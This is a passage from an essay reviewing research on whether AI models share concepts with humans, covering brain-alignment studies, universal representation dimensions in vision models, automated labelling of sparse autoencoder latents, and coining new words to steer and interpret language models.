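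In the real data, the models' clusters always had lower scores than the human categories, but the comparison favours the models. The formula uses distances between the models' own representations, and the clustering method, k-means, minimises those same distances, so categories from any other source were almost bound to score higher. Human categories might be just as compact in whatever space the brain uses. The typicality result is therefore better evidence that people draw distinctions which the models' representations lack.

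### Do larger models resemble the brain more?

If models and people are converging on one model of the world, better models should have more brain-like activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. In most of them, researchers gave a model and a person the same text, sound or pictures and fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the person's brain activity. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and measured brain activity.

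López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports convergence. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size, and two other groups also found better alignment in larger models. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A wider layer gives the linear map more inputs, so the layer may predict brain activity better without being more brain-like, much as width inflates CKA.

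The evidence on competence is also mixed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, was almost as well aligned with the brain as models trained on billions. More text improved next-word prediction but not alignment. Instruction tuning raised alignment by an average of 6% in one comparison of 25 models, but made no significant difference in another that controlled for size. Training on several modalities helped more consistently. The case that scale itself makes models more brain-like seems weaker than the review suggests.

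### Are the shared features the human ones?

None of this establishes whether the brain-like features are the ones that models share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this for image networks. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are its directions of variation, ordered from largest to smallest and all at right angles. They then gave each of more than 200,000 components two scores:

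universality = median, over other networks, of how well their activations predict the component

brain similarity = average, over people, of how well their fMRI activity predicts it

Both scores are correlations between the predicted and real values, computed on 872 photographs that eight people had viewed in a scanner. The networks came in three sets: 20 copies of the same design with different starting weights, 19 designs trained on the same task, and nine networks of one design trained on different tasks.

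Most components scored close to zero on both measures, so neither the other networks nor the brain shared them. A small group scored high on both. Across all components, the correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the set. Very few components were brain-like but specific to some networks.

Part of this correlation arises because large components are easier to predict from anything. When Chen and Bonner controlled for the components' rank by size, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. In untrained networks it was even higher, at 0.84, because photographs produce some regularities in any network. But the components shared by untrained networks were much less brain-like than those shared by trained ones, so learning must account for much of the resemblance to the brain.

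The overlap with the brain seems broad and simple. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components, its RSA score with the visual cortex rose slightly. Similarly, Koepke and colleagues found that image and language models agreed best on only three directions. In a late layer, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs into themes such as people, sports, animals and food. These components had an RSA score of 0.37 with representations of the photographs' captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal.

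Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, brought in human judgements as well. They showed 162 image models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of the THINGS objects, and computed how similar each model found every pair. They then approximated each model's table of similarities, S, as:

S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

W has one row for each photograph and 50 columns, each of which is a dimension like "food" in the tomato and milk example. The researchers paired the dimensions of every two models one to one, measured how closely each pair agreed, and corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its counterparts in all the other models. The highest score was 0.54, whereas repeated runs on a single model typically reached 0.84, so even the most widely shared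 dimensions varied a good deal between models.

People then looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension and said whether they shared a meaning, a look, both or neither. They found neither in 78% of the least universal dimensions but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a shared meaning, with or without a shared look. The raters were moderately consistent, with a typical rater agreeing with the majority 67% of the time.

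The shared dimensions also better predicted people's choices in the odd-one-out task. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted people's choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (0.74).

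The features that image models share with each other tend to be ones they also share with people. Further training that made models' similarity judgements more like people's raised universality in eight of nine models, as we would expect if people organise objects in much the same way as the models' shared features do. But the photographs all show everyday objects that have names, and people built the models for tasks that people care about, so a dimension that sorted fluid flows or protein shapes had little chance to appear.

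Two of the results are less encouraging for a universal vocabulary. The universality of a model's dimensions was unrelated to its accuracy or size, so there was no sign that better models converge on these dimensions. The less universal dimensions also contributed about as much to each model's table of similarities as the more universal ones. An explanation in shared, nameable terms would therefore leave out a large part of how each model arranges pictures.

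### Putting latents into words

A sparse autoencoder has far too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers usually automate the work:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages where a latent is most active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short label.
3. A language model then sees only the label and some new passages, and predicts where the latent will be active.
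4. The label's score is how well the predictions match the latent's real activity.

The score depends heavily on which new passages the test uses. For example, the label "stop" is too broad for the feature for "don't stop" and "can't stop". If the test has ten passages that activate the feature and 90 random ones that don't contain the word "stop", the label still gives the right prediction for all 100. If 40 of the random passages are instead about bus stops and stop signs, the label is right only 60% of the time. A high score can therefore mean that the test had no passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

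A fluent label can also describe a concept that the passages don't share. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for a library of more than 33,000 concepts labelled by a language model. Some passages may have only similar wording in common, but a language model may still give them a confident name, which another language model then approves. The paper's remedy is to test whether people recognise the concept from the words that are unusually common in its passages, and whether the automatic label is at least as good as labels that people write independently.

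Some features have no standard name but can be described with an ordinary phrase, such as DINOv2's latent for scenes that tilt to the left. But Barez and colleagues count something as a concept whether or not people can understand it. Verbal descriptions of activations don't solve the problem of expressing concepts people lack, because they too are limited to existing words.

### New words for machine concepts

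Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose inventing new words, or neologisms. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had never thought of and still don't understand.

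They argue that new words would help even where an old one seems to fit. OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment, and they would be more likely to check if it had a new one. A good word also has a useful level of detail, more specific than "thing" but more general than a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table.

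One objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, roughly as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that machines that surpass people will have more concepts that people lack. This is plausible for Go or protein folding but less so for everyday objects. Another objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but point out that life without the word "house" would be cumbersome, and nobody could form "houseboat". That is a good case for new words, but it weakens the claim in the paper's title, because it implies that the existing vocabulary is inconvenient rather than inadequate.

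To create a neologism, they add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training data consist of requests that contain the new word, each with a response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. They tried this with three meanings on a Gemma model:

- **Length.** The model never met requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. When a new word replaced "ensure" in the request, it did so much more often.
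- **Variety.** Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the model nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. A new word for "different" made its guesses far more varied.
- **The model's own idea of a good answer.** The model scored its own answers out of 5, and the new word learned to stand for the high-scoring ones. Requests for "extremely good" answers in this sense averaged 3.8, and requests for "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

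The first two experiments convey human concepts to the model. Only the last conveys the model's concepts to people, and they learned little from it beyond that the model favors effusive answers and disfavors refusals.

A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple properties, such as flattery or a short answer, on Gemma-3-4B. On average, using the word moved the model's answers 92% of the way from their usual style to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked the model a list of questions about each word, had Gemini summarise its replies, and used the summary in place of the word. The summaries moved the answers 83% of the way, while the best single synonym the model offered moved them only 39%.

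Some of these synonyms would puzzle a person. For a word that meant "one sentence long", Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. So two models can share an association that people don't have, although both come from Google and may have learned it from similar data. People could still make some sense of the association, since a "lack answer" might well be one that lacks something.

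The best candidate for a concept without a human name was "more probable according to Gemini". A new word for this concept produced suitable answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People can use such a word to control the model without understanding what makes an answer probable.

New words also need separate training for each model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that translation performance nearly halved when a newly coined word replaced a near-synonym. A word that works in one model therefore may not work in another.

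### Learning an unfamiliar concept

A new word is of little use if people can't learn what it means. The best evidence that people can sometimes learn new concepts from an AI model comes from chess. As Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recount, Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that went beyond human knowledge but that people might be able to learn. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for concepts players already had, such as king safety. Schut and colleagues successfully taught the new concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title.

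Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim explain the choice of pupils with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond what they can do unaided. World champions are the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas. The result doesn't show that an ordinary club player could learn them, or that a different chess program would have the same ones.
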